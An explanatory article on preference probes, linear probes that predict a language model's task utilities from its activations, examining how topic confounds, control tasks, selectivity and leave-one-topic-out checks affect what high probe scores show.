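# When preference probes read text features instead of a language model's preferences

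## How a preference probe is built, and how it can score well for the wrong reason

A preference probe is a small statistical model that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict which tasks or outcomes the language model will choose. Language models choose fairly consistently between pairs of options, and a probe could help explain what inside them produces those choices. It could also supplement what a model writes about its own likes and dislikes, which is weak evidence by itself because the model's training text is full of people describing theirs.

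The internal numbers a probe reads carry information about nearly everything in the text. Suppose a model usually picks a maths problem over a request to write an insult. A probe can then predict the model's picks well by detecting maths, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model has an internal state that amounts to preferring one task to another.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Most probes use the activations of the residual stream. As *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes, a token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which token it is. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something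 to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token. The residual stream is this running vector, which has 5,376 entries per token in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google.

Information also moves forwards between tokens, so a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The end of a prompt is therefore the natural place to look for a summary of the whole prompt. A single token's vector can hold a lot of information. In one experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object of a sentence with high accuracy from the vector a language model had computed for the full stop.

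A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. To sort texts into categories, it computes one such sum per category and picks the category with the largest. To predict a quantity, it uses the sum as the prediction. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from other information in the vector, and then its success would reveal little about the language model. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* gives this as the reason for keeping probes linear, but notes that simplicity makes the problem less likely without ruling it out.

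*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists earlier work that used linear probes to find syntax, sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, uncertainty and whether the model's answer is correct. The activations used to train a preference probe also contain all of these features, and several of them plausibly correlate with what a model prefers.

### From choices to utilities

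In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built a preference probe for two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. They first gave the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose which one to complete. This step didn't use the model's activations.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Utility Engineering*, where they mostly asked models about states of the world. They gave a model two outcomes (one was "You receive a pet parrot"), asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. Economists would call these answers stated preferences, and a model's choice of which task to carry out a revealed preference. Gilg and colleagues rely on revealed preferences.

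Thousands of separate choices are awkward to predict from activations, so the next step condenses them into one number per task, called its utility. This only makes sense if the choices are consistent. If a model picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, no ranking fits its choices. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often such cycles occur in models of different sizes and found that the probability falls below 1% in the largest ones. A ranking is therefore a fair summary of large models' choices, at least when the question is always asked the same way.

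Choices still vary from one trial to the next, and the utilities have to allow for that. Gilg and colleagues fitted a utility μ for every task so that

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two tasks with equal utilities give 50%. A gap of 1 gives the better task an 84% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 98%. The fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, searches for the set of utilities under which the observed choices would have been most probable. Only the gaps matter: adding 5 to every utility would change no prediction, so a utility of 1.2 means nothing until someone compares it with another.

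The formula is a simple case of the one that Mazeika and colleagues use, known as a Thurstonian model. There each option has a utility that fluctuates around its mean μ with its own variance σ², and the gap between two means counts for less when the options fluctuate more:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

If the square root equals 1 for every pair, this is the formula above.

Gilg and colleagues drew 6,000 prompts from five public collections: WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), Alpaca (short instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (harmful requests of the kind that models tend to refuse) and STRESS-TEST (requests that set one value against another). In the training portion, WildChat, Alpaca and MATH each supply about a quarter of the tasks, BailBench about a tenth and STRESS-TEST the rest. The pool therefore mixes very different kinds of text, which the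 models treat very differently. Among the tasks whose utilities were best measured, the three that Gemma liked least in its ordinary assistant role were all harmful requests, including one about bribing disgruntled employees for leaks.

### From activations to a predicted utility

The next step uses the utilities but not the pairs. The researchers gave the model each task separately, as an ordinary user request, and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, using the special token that closes the user's turn for Gemma and the last token before the reply for Qwen. By then the model had processed the whole task but written nothing. Because each recording covers only one task, the probe cannot work by comparing two options, and whatever it detects must already be present before the model starts to reply.

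The probe is then a linear formula,

μ̂ = wᵀx + b

in which x is the recorded vector, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is a constant and μ̂ is the predicted utility. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector, since it also picks out a direction in the space of activations: tasks that lie further along it get higher predictions.

They had 4,000 tasks to fit w. For Gemma that means more weights than examples, and ordinary regression could match the training utilities perfectly, noise included, while predicting new ones badly. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

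Σ (μᵢ − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + α Σ wⱼ²

where the first sum runs over the training tasks and the second over the weights. A larger α forces the weights closer to zero. Nothing in the training data fixes the right α, so the researchers tried several values on another 1,000 tasks and kept the best. The choice turned out not to matter much. On Gemma the correlation on those tasks was 0.865 with α at 1,000, 0.870 at about 4,600 and 0.862 at about 21,500. A last group of 1,000 tasks served for testing, and the utilities for testing came from a separate run of choices, so that flukes in the training run could not help the probe.

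Two numbers describe how well such a probe does. The first is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Its square gives the share of the variation in one list that the other accounts for. The second is pairwise accuracy, the share of task pairs in which the probe predicts a higher utility for the task the model prefers. Random guessing would get 50%.

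On tasks outside the training set, Gilg and colleagues report correlations (r) of about 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, which means the probes explain about 75% and 89% of the variation in utilities. These are high figures for a weighted sum of a single token's activations. Accuracy builds up gradually from layer to layer. On Gemma, a probe at layer 2 already reaches about 0.6, and the best results come from a broad plateau between layers 26 and 35. A model has done very little processing by layer 2, so it seems likely that much of the 0.6 comes from cues about what kind of task it is.

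### Evaluative and descriptive

The researchers were looking for an evaluative representation, which they define as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation, by contrast, encodes a property of the thing itself. Their example is an ice cream, which one can represent as good or as cold. The two go together for someone who likes cold food on a hot day, but they are still different things to represent, because in January the ice cream is just as cold and perhaps no longer good.

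"This is a competition maths problem" is a descriptive statement, and so is "this request would hurt somebody", even though most people who say the second disapprove of the request. Descriptive features can be the reason for a preference, and a model may well choose maths problems because they are maths problems. But when the preference changes and the task does not, an evaluative state should change while a descriptive state stays the same. So in addition to prediction, Gilg and colleagues require that the probe's output change when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and that pushing the activations along the preference vector change what the model chooses.

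A model's preferences are also easy to confuse with what machine learning calls preference data. Raters mark which of two replies is better, and developers train models on these marked pairs. A probe can predict the marks from a model's activations too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) takes the final-token activations for the chosen and the rejected reply to the same prompt, subtracts one from the other, and trains a linear classifier to tell which one was subtracted. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* uses similar probes to label new training data, on the grounds that pretrained models already encode the relevant information.

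Neither result shows what the model itself would choose. A model can encode which reply a rater would favour without favouring that reply itself, just as it can encode which team won a match. Mazeika and colleagues make the same point about reward models, which developers train to imitate raters' judgements and which "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values". A model's preferences will often agree with raters' preferences, since developers train models to produce what raters like. This agreement is another reason why a probe with a high score may be detecting raters' preferences instead of the model's.

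### A probe that detects only maths

An invented example shows how well a probe can score using a single descriptive feature. Half of the tasks in a pool are maths, with a mean utility of +1, and the other half are not, with a mean of −1. Within each half, the utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75. The model therefore prefers maths on average, but it also likes some tasks much better than others within each half. The probe outputs +1 for every maths task and −1 for every other task.

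The total variance of the utilities is the variance between the two halves plus the variance within them, 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625. The probe captures all of the variance between the halves and none of the variance within them, so its correlation with the utilities is √(1 / 1.5625) = 0.8.

Pairwise accuracy is measured on pairs of tasks drawn at random. In half the pairs, one task is maths and the other is not. The utility gap between them averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06, so the maths task has the higher utility in about 97% of these pairs. In the other half, both tasks are maths or neither is. The probe gives them identical scores, so it can only guess and is right 50% of the time. Overall pairwise accuracy is the average of 97% and 50%, or about 73.5%.

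Yet this probe carries no information about which maths problem the model would rather do. Its correlation with utility is zero within each half.

If the standard deviation inside each half shrinks to 0.5, r rises to 0.89, but pairwise accuracy stays just below 75% because the probe still has to guess on same-topic pairs. Accuracy is the safer measure only when there are few topics. Gilg and colleagues sorted their tasks into 14 topics. If these were equal in size, only one random pair in fourteen would fall within a topic, and guessing on those pairs would lower accuracy by less than four percentage points.

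A probe that reads only the topic, and reads it perfectly, reaches an r equal to the square root of the share of variance in utilities that lies between topics. Topics would have to account for about 75% of that variance for such a probe to match the Gemma result, and about 89% to match the Qwen result. Whether they do depends on the task pool and the model, and can't be determined from the correlation alone.

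The same goes for the probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained on their own outcomes. The accuracy of those probes rose with model size and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers took this to suggest that the models contain utility representations. They may be right, but larger models also encode the content of a sentence better, so a probe that reads content would improve with size too.

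Statisticians call a feature like "is this maths?" a confound because it correlates with preference in the data, so a probe can predict preference by reading the feature. Besides the topic, a preference probe may pick up a text's wording, style or emotional tone, the order or format of the answers, the collection a prompt came from, or the reply the model is about to give.

Gilg and colleagues raise the worry about topic themselves, and they compare their probes with ones trained on text embeddings from a separate model. They also found a real case of the invented example in Gemma. They trained a probe at layer 32, removed its direction from the activations so that the next probe could not use it, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. On held-out tasks from the same pool, r barely fell from one round to the next, but on topics kept out of training, it collapsed after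 the first removal. They interpret the later directions as encoding confounds specific to particular topics. Several probes of the same model therefore had nearly the same score on the original pool, but only the first carried over to new topics, and a researcher who looked only at that score could not have told them apart.

This problem matters outside research papers because probes take little compute and developers already use their readings to judge how far to believe what models report about themselves. A probe needs one pass through the model per task, while direct measurement needs many comparisons. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model's task preferences correlate with readings from emotion probes. It counts this among the signs that make it slightly more confident in the model's self-reports, though it calls such convergence modest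 evidence.

A confound can make a probe agree with a model's self-report. If a model has learned to write that it enjoys maths, and a probe has learned to detect maths, the self-report and the probe will match on every maths task. Both depend on the same words in the prompt, so the match adds no evidence beyond the self-report. Disagreement is hard to interpret too. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used three methods to measure how far the model suspected it was being tested: probes, a tool that turns activations into text, and asking the model afterwards. The measures correlated only weakly. Anthropic suggests that such awareness may have several facets, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed.

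## Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers questioned what a probe's accuracy proves before preference probes existed. In the late 2010s, probes trained to find grammar in language models scored very well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether these scores meant that the models encoded grammar, or only that the probes had learned it from the labels. They proposed training the same kind of probe on made-up labels and measuring its accuracy on them.

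### A random label for every word

The main task is part-of-speech tagging. ELMo, a language model from 2018, computes a vector for each word in a sentence. The probe uses that vector to predict one of 45 tags for the word, such as singular noun or adjective. The training data has about 40,000 sentences.

To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw a random tag for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary). They draw from the distribution of the real tags, so that common tags stay common. Then they label every occurrence of a word in the corpus with that word's random tag and train a new probe on these labels.

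Suppose "pizza" is randomly assigned the tag for past-tense verbs. It then has that tag in every sentence, and knowing English doesn't help predict it. The probe has to identify the word "pizza" from its vector and learn its tag from the training data. This works on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well a probe can memorise labels for individual words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

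| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the multilayer probes (small neural networks with a hidden layer) are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy could come largely from memorization. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowers real accuracy by 0.1 points and raises selectivity by 12. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a multilayer probe did slightly better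 on the control than on the real labels (93.0% against 92.3%).

An older check is to train the probe on an untrained network. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer tags the part of speech of 96.6% of words correctly. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, kept its word embeddings, and got 96.3%. The selectivities differ more, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, and a probe can tag many words correctly just by recognising them. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer is less able to rely on word identity and must be using something that ELMo learned, which the nearly equal accuracies don't show.

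### The lookup table and other objections

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. The table gives each word seen in training the tag it had in training, and gives each new word the most common tag. If 3% of the words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of those, the table is right 97.4% of the time. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when learning a language depends so much on memory.

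Hewitt and Liang could reply that the control is meant to detect memorisation, which is what a lookup table does. But the example still shows that control accuracy is a poor measure of a probe's complexity, since a very simple procedure gets the top score.

Pimentel and colleagues object more fundamentally to the question itself, calling the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. If the aim is to estimate how much information the vectors contain about a property, the most accurate probe is best, however complex it is. This argument leads them to the awkward conclusion that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them as long as every sentence gets its own vectors.

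The same is true of preferences. With the model and its instructions fixed, a task's utility depends only on its text, so the text contains all the information about the utility. A powerful enough probe could extract it, if necessary by running a copy of the model. Researchers want to know whether the model has already worked out the utility in a form that its later layers can easily use. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and leave it to others to define.

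They also propose an alternative, which keeps the real labels and weakens the input. A control function c replaces the model's vector R with something poorer, such as a fixed vector for the word that ignores the rest of the sentence. The gain is then

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where T is the tag and H is the uncertainty that remains about it, in bits. For English, the uncertainty starts at 3.61 bits. FastText, which supplies one fixed vector per word, reduces it to 0.39 bits, and BERT, a Google model that takes the sentence into account, reduces it to 0.23. The gain is 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than fastText.

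I think a control function suits preference probes better than random labels do, because the researcher chooses which information the function keeps. If it keeps only whether a task is maths, a probe that detects only maths has a gain of zero.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a probe can only memorise a random label for "pizza" if the vector makes "pizza" easy to recognise. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for any success, since random labels cannot be in the model. If that were true, accuracy would not depend on which network the probe reads. They trained probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. On the random tags, a multilayer probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% with GPT-2 to 45.7% with the reset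 copy, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

This matters when people use selectivity to rank methods. Li and colleagues' own method, which learns a prefix that prompts the model to output the tag, had the lowest selectivity of the three. But it learned the least by itself when tested on the reset network. There it tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, about the same as always guessing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.9%.

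Negative selectivity is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports it for two grammatical properties at every stage of a model's training, and explains that word identity is easier to read from the residual stream than these properties. Selectivity still rose steadily during training. A negative value therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the property.

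### Counting bits instead of errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In one version, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block is 0.1% of the data, and each label in it takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on what Bob has received so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so it takes almost none if the probe confidently predicted it and many if the probe confidently predicted a different label. They retrain on the larger set and repeat this until all the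 labels are sent. If the pattern is easy to find in the vectors, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits is small.

On ELMo's word embeddings, a multilayer probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the code was much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the first layer above the embeddings, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags with a code length of 96 kilobits, and 91.9% on the random tags with 515 kilobits. Code length was also more stable across probe settings. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

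This is a clear improvement for separating real structure from memorised labels, but it would not help against a confound and might make the problem worse. Whether a task involves maths is a simple feature that a probe can probably learn from a few dozen tasks. Utilities that closely track this feature will have a short code even if the vectors contain no other information about what the model prefers.

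### Three controls for a preference probe

Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur between training and testing, but tasks mostly don't recur. Gilg and colleagues test their probes on tasks outside the training set, so memorizing the utilities of individual training tasks doesn't help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how models count the letters in words, argues that control tasks don't apply when every test item is new.

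Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, likewise use control tasks for words but not for whole texts, and compare their text-level probes with an untrained network. A preference researcher could similarly train a probe to predict Gemma's utilities from the activations of an untrained copy of Gemma. Those activations still depend on the words in the task, so the probe's score would roughly indicate how well vocabulary predicts the utilities. But if a probe on the trained model scores higher, that may only be because the trained model recognises topics better.

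Random labels can still be useful with some adjustment. The first design shuffles the utilities across tasks and retrains the probe. On new tasks, the correlation should then be about zero. With 1,000 test tasks, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the 0.867 that Gilg and colleagues report for Gemma is far above what chance would produce.

The control probe should use the same penalty on large weights as the real one, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), because a penalty tuned on shuffled labels would shrink the weights toward zero. The control also needs more than one shuffle. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles for each of three training runs of the model. On a task where guessing gets 50%, its average control accuracies all lie between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes are almost perfect.

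*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and tests against the real ones. It describes this as a check on the association between labels and representation, and runs a separate control for what surface text can predict. Using separate controls seems right. If a probe does well after shuffling, something is wrong with the experiment. Otherwise, the original score reflects a real association between the labels and something in the activations, which could be the topic of the text rather than a preference.

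The second design gives each task a random utility and uses that same utility wherever the task appears. When every task appears once, this is practically the same as shuffling. The design becomes useful when a dataset contains several versions of a task, such as different wordings or the same task under different persona prompts. If some versions are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can memorise the task's utility, and the control score will rise above zero. Shuffling row by row would hide this problem, because each version would get a different utility.

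*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control of this kind for a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, assigning each question a fixed random letter. Probe selectivity is above 25 points at one readout position and below 10 at another. The paper takes the lower selectivity as evidence that the second position carries no information specific to the answer.

When no task appears in both the training and test sets, subtracting the control score can mislead. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* also probes for numerical properties of word sequences, and keeps the training and test sequences separate. The control probes for these properties do worse than a constant guess, so their scores are negative, and subtracting them makes selectivity higher than the real probe's score. In such cases, the real probe's score is the better number to report.

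The third design gives each topic a random utility, which every task on that topic shares. This is the closest match to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because topics recur. It shows how easily this kind of probe can read the topic. With only 14 topics, as in Gilg and colleagues' pool, the result will depend a good deal on which utilities are drawn, so the control needs many repetitions. Errors in the topic labels will also lower the score. Gilg and colleagues compared two language models as topic labellers and found that they agreed on 88% of tasks.

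*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies a useful variant to positions in a model's reasoning. A probe could infer the position and predict the usual success rate there. To test for this, the paper gives each position a random label and also shuffles the real labels within each position. The shuffling keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between the labels and the hidden states. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the shuffled-label control. A preference researcher could shuffle utilities within each topic in the same way.

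The maths example, in which topic alone gives a correlation of 0.8, shows how these controls differ on two hypothetical models. In the first, the vector the probe reads encodes only whether a task is maths. In the second, it also encodes the utility itself, without noise. The real probe scores 0.8 on the first model and 1 on the second.

| Control labels | Control score, either model | Selectivity, vector holds only maths | Selectivity, vector also holds utility |
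|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities shuffled across all tasks | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Random utility per task, all test tasks new | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Random utility per topic | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Utilities shuffled within each topic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

The probe that detects only maths looks excellent under the first two controls. Assigning a random utility to each topic gives it negative selectivity, which is a reasonable warning. But even a perfect preference probe gets only zero, so this control can never rule out that a probe reads only the topic. Shuffling within topics works best, because the control score then measures what a probe can achieve from topic alone, and any score above it must come from something else.

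The two models have the same control score in every row, so their selectivities always differ by 0.2, the difference between their real scores. This is because the control probe is a separate probe with its own weights. It shows what a probe could read from these vectors rather than what the real probe did read. A control only changes the baseline subtracted from the real score, and the researcher has to know which confound to worry about to choose the right baseline. Shuffling within topics would not reveal a probe that reads the length of the task, or one that tells algebra from geometry if both count as maths.

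### What high selectivity leaves open

Selectivity works well against the error it was designed to catch. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained multilayer probes on six models for a task about the colours of objects. The right answer was among the probe's top ten predictions at least 82% of the time in every model, but control probes did as well or better in all six, so the paper reports that the information could not be decoded. I suspect the scores were high because ten predictions cover most of the common colours.

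A confound is a different kind of error from memorisation. A probe that reads the topic uses a feature that the model encodes, that a linear probe can easily read, and that predicts preference on new tasks from the same pool. Shuffling breaks the link between this feature and the utilities, just as it would for a true preference representation. In both cases, the control score drops to zero and selectivity is high.

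Gilg and colleagues' later Gemma probes, which worked on the original pool but not on new topics, are probably a real case. A control task with shuffled utilities would have given all of them high selectivity.

A probe can have high selectivity without encoding the target property. In the maths example, the probe's selectivity against shuffled utilities is 0.8, the highest that its score of 0.8 allows, but its vector encodes only whether the task is maths. This example contradicts the statement by Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

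The sentence can be defended if "encodes" means little more than "correlates with", since a vector that separates maths from everything else carries information about utility and accounts for 64% of the variance in utility. But the survey's claim is clearly stronger than that. In the same discussion, it warns that a probe may detect a feature that is only spuriously correlated with its target, and gives the correlation between word frequency and part of speech as an example. It also recommends control tasks for telling genuine decodability from "spurious exploitation", but they can do this only for a confound that someone has built into the control.

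Hewitt and Liang make the narrower claim that selectivity puts a probe's accuracy in the context of its capacity to memorise. The survey's practical advice, to treat probe results as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model, is also sounder than that sentence.

### Do utility probes improve faster than other probes?

Control tasks are also relevant to a dispute over Mazeika and colleagues' finding that utility probes improve with model size. Sceptics suspect that small models have much the same preferences as large ones and that the measurements are just noisier for small models. Defenders reply that the probe results refute this, because probes use the model's internal activations and also do better in larger models.

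I don't think this reply works, because the probe's target comes from the model's answers. If the answers are noisy, so are the fitted utilities, and no probe can predict the noise. Suppose two measurements of a small model's utilities correlate at 0.6, while two measurements of a large model's utilities correlate at 0.95. By a standard formula, the best possible probe would reach a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, on the small model and √0.95, or 0.97, on the large one, even if both models represent their preferences equally well.

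Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models assign a lottery a utility closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. This is evidence of more orderly choices, but less noise could also explain at least part of the trend.

Probes for almost any target might improve with model size, because larger models encode content better and have more layers from which a researcher can pick the best result. The researcher therefore needs to check whether probes for other targets improve as fast as utility probes. Random utilities assigned by topic would be a good control, because they also give each outcome a number, so the researcher can use the same probe and score. If utility probe scores rose from 0.5 to 0.8 across a family of models while control scores rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the improvement would not be specific to the model's utilities. If utility probes improved faster,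 the researcher would still have to correct for noise in the measured utilities, since the random ones have none.

Larger models have better representations in general, so defenders have asked why utility representations should improve faster than others. Utility representations could exist and improve at the same pace as the rest, but then the trend with model size would not be evidence that they exist.

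## Probes that read the topic of a task

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), a research report Gilg wrote before the paper with Beckmann and others, describes a preference probe for Gemma-3-27B. Gilg used a language model to sort the report's 10,000 tasks into twelve topics. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction, and strongly avoided harmful requests and neighbouring topics such as security and law. When Gilg repeated the measurement with other random seeds, the new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94. A probe trained on these tasks can therefore learn a large, stable pattern of preferences between topics, in addition to anything specific to individual tasks.

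Two features of the fitting procedure push it towards that pattern. The procedure minimises squared error over the whole pool, so when topics differ a lot in average utility, weights that tell maths from harmful requests remove a lot of error at once. The penalty on large weights also favours whatever varies most in the activations. Take a direction along which the activations have a standard deviation of s, and assume that it is uncorrelated with the other directions. Ridge regression then keeps only a fraction of the weight that ordinary regression would give it:

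fraction kept = n s² / (n s² + α)

Here n is the number of training tasks and α is the strength of the penalty. When n is 4,000 and α is about 4,600, a direction with a standard deviation of 10 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps 18%. If the model encodes topic in the first direction and its preference between maths problems in the second, the probe will mostly read topic, even though the activations contain both.

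### Leaving one topic out

The usual check is to train the probe on all topics except one, test it on the held-out topic, and repeat for each topic. A probe that has only learned which topics the model likes won't have learned whether the model likes the held-out one.

The maths detector from the first section, which had a correlation of 0.8 on its invented pool, fails this check badly. When maths is left out, the training tasks no longer differ on the one feature the detector uses, so it can do no better than predict the training mean, −1, for every maths problem. When the other half of the pool is left out, it predicts +1 for everything that isn't maths. The correlation across both sets of predictions is −0.8. A similar effect occurs with more topics, because removing a liked topic lowers the training mean, and a probe with no useful information about that topic then predicts values that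 are too low for it.

Tests across topics show that real preference probes don't work only as lists of liked and disliked topics. Gilg's first probe had a correlation of 0.86 on ordinary test tasks and 0.82 across topics. In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues used 14 topics and found that the correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen.

The drop for Qwen is larger than it looks, because the share of variance its probe fails to explain (one minus the squared correlation) more than doubles, from 11% to 24%. For Gemma, that share rises from 25% to 30%. The Qwen probe's very high score on the original pool therefore depended partly on having seen other tasks on the same topic. A confound could explain this, but a probe may also need examples from a topic to learn how the model's evaluation shows up there.

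The cross-topic score also depends on how the researchers combine the topics. For the figures above, Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all the held-out topics and computed one correlation. A probe can do well on this measure by predicting the average preference for each topic, even if it ranks no two tasks within a topic correctly. In the experiment that removed probe directions one after another, they instead computed a correlation within each held-out topic and averaged the results, so predicting a topic's average does not raise the score. That score collapsed after the first removal, so the first direction must rank tasks within unfamiliar topics to some extent. This is better evidence than the pooled 0.834 that the probe is not just a topic detector.

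### Features that topics share

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* justifies the check by arguing that a probe that picks up purely descriptive features should struggle on a new topic. But this holds only for features that are confined to one topic. Harmfulness, difficulty, length and whether a question has a definite answer are all descriptive features that occur across many topics.

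Harmfulness is the most worrying of these. Suppose there are 14 topics of equal size, four of which consist of harmful requests under different headings. Tasks have a mean utility of −2 in those four topics and +0.8 in the other ten, with a standard deviation of 0.75 within each topic. A probe that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" reaches a correlation of about 0.86. If one of the harmful topics is left out of training, the probe still learns the same distinction from the other three. It therefore makes the same predictions, and its correlation across topics is also about 0.86. The check doesn't distinguish this probe from one that reads the model's preferences.

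The real topics overlap in a similar way. The list in the first report has separate categories for harmful requests, security and legal questions, attempts to manipulate the model, and sensitive creative writing. Leaving out one category still leaves many requests that Gemma tends to dislike for similar reasons. A stricter check would leave out all of these categories at once, and the harm detector would then predict +0.8 for every harmful request.

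Imprecise labels cause a smaller leak, because some tasks on a held-out topic stay in the training data. Among the tasks that Gemma likes best when it plays a mathematician, Gilg and colleagues list one about coprime integers that is labelled "coding", so it stays in training when the researchers leave out maths. A physics problem about colliding steel balls is labelled "math". Some labels, such as "other", are catch-alls, and leaving them out doesn't remove any particular subject.

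A result on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, shows another way the check can mislead. In the first report, Gilg found a correlation of 0.915 on ordinary held-out tasks for this model, but poor results on safety topics. The probe predicted those topics better when its training data excluded them than when it included them. Gilg's explanation is that the model refused about 35% of harmful requests and 34% of security and legal ones, which made their utilities noisy, and that training on this noise made the probe worse. If so, a good score on a held-out safety topic partly reflects the benefit of not training on noisy utilities. Anyone who compares scores with and without a topic needs to know how reliable its utilities are.

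### Removing one data source

Gilg and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on the mix of tasks. The 4,000 training tasks came from five source collections. They removed one collection at a time, along with every comparison that involved a task from it. They then refitted the utilities to the remaining choices, trained a new probe at layer 32 of Gemma, and compared the new utilities and probe with the originals.

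| Source removed | Training tasks lost | Correlation of new and old utilities | Cosine between new and old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 999 | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH | 1,004 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| BailBench | 400 | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST | 602 | 0.974 | 0.801 |

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in Gemma's residual stream would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even the lowest value in the table, 0.705, is far above chance.

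The BailBench row is the most informative about topic. Removing BailBench's harmful requests barely changes the preference vector, so its direction doesn't depend on contrasting that one block of obviously bad tasks with everything else. The probe could still be reading harmfulness, because WildChat and STRESS-TEST also contain some unpleasant requests.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Removing Alpaca or MATH changes the direction noticeably, which could mean that the probe relied on features particular to those tasks, or that a probe with more weights than examples shifts whenever it loses a quarter of its data. Removing 1,000 tasks at random would show how much of the change comes from the smaller sample. The old and new probes also share at least three quarters of their training tasks, and therefore much of the same noise, which makes their directions look more alike.

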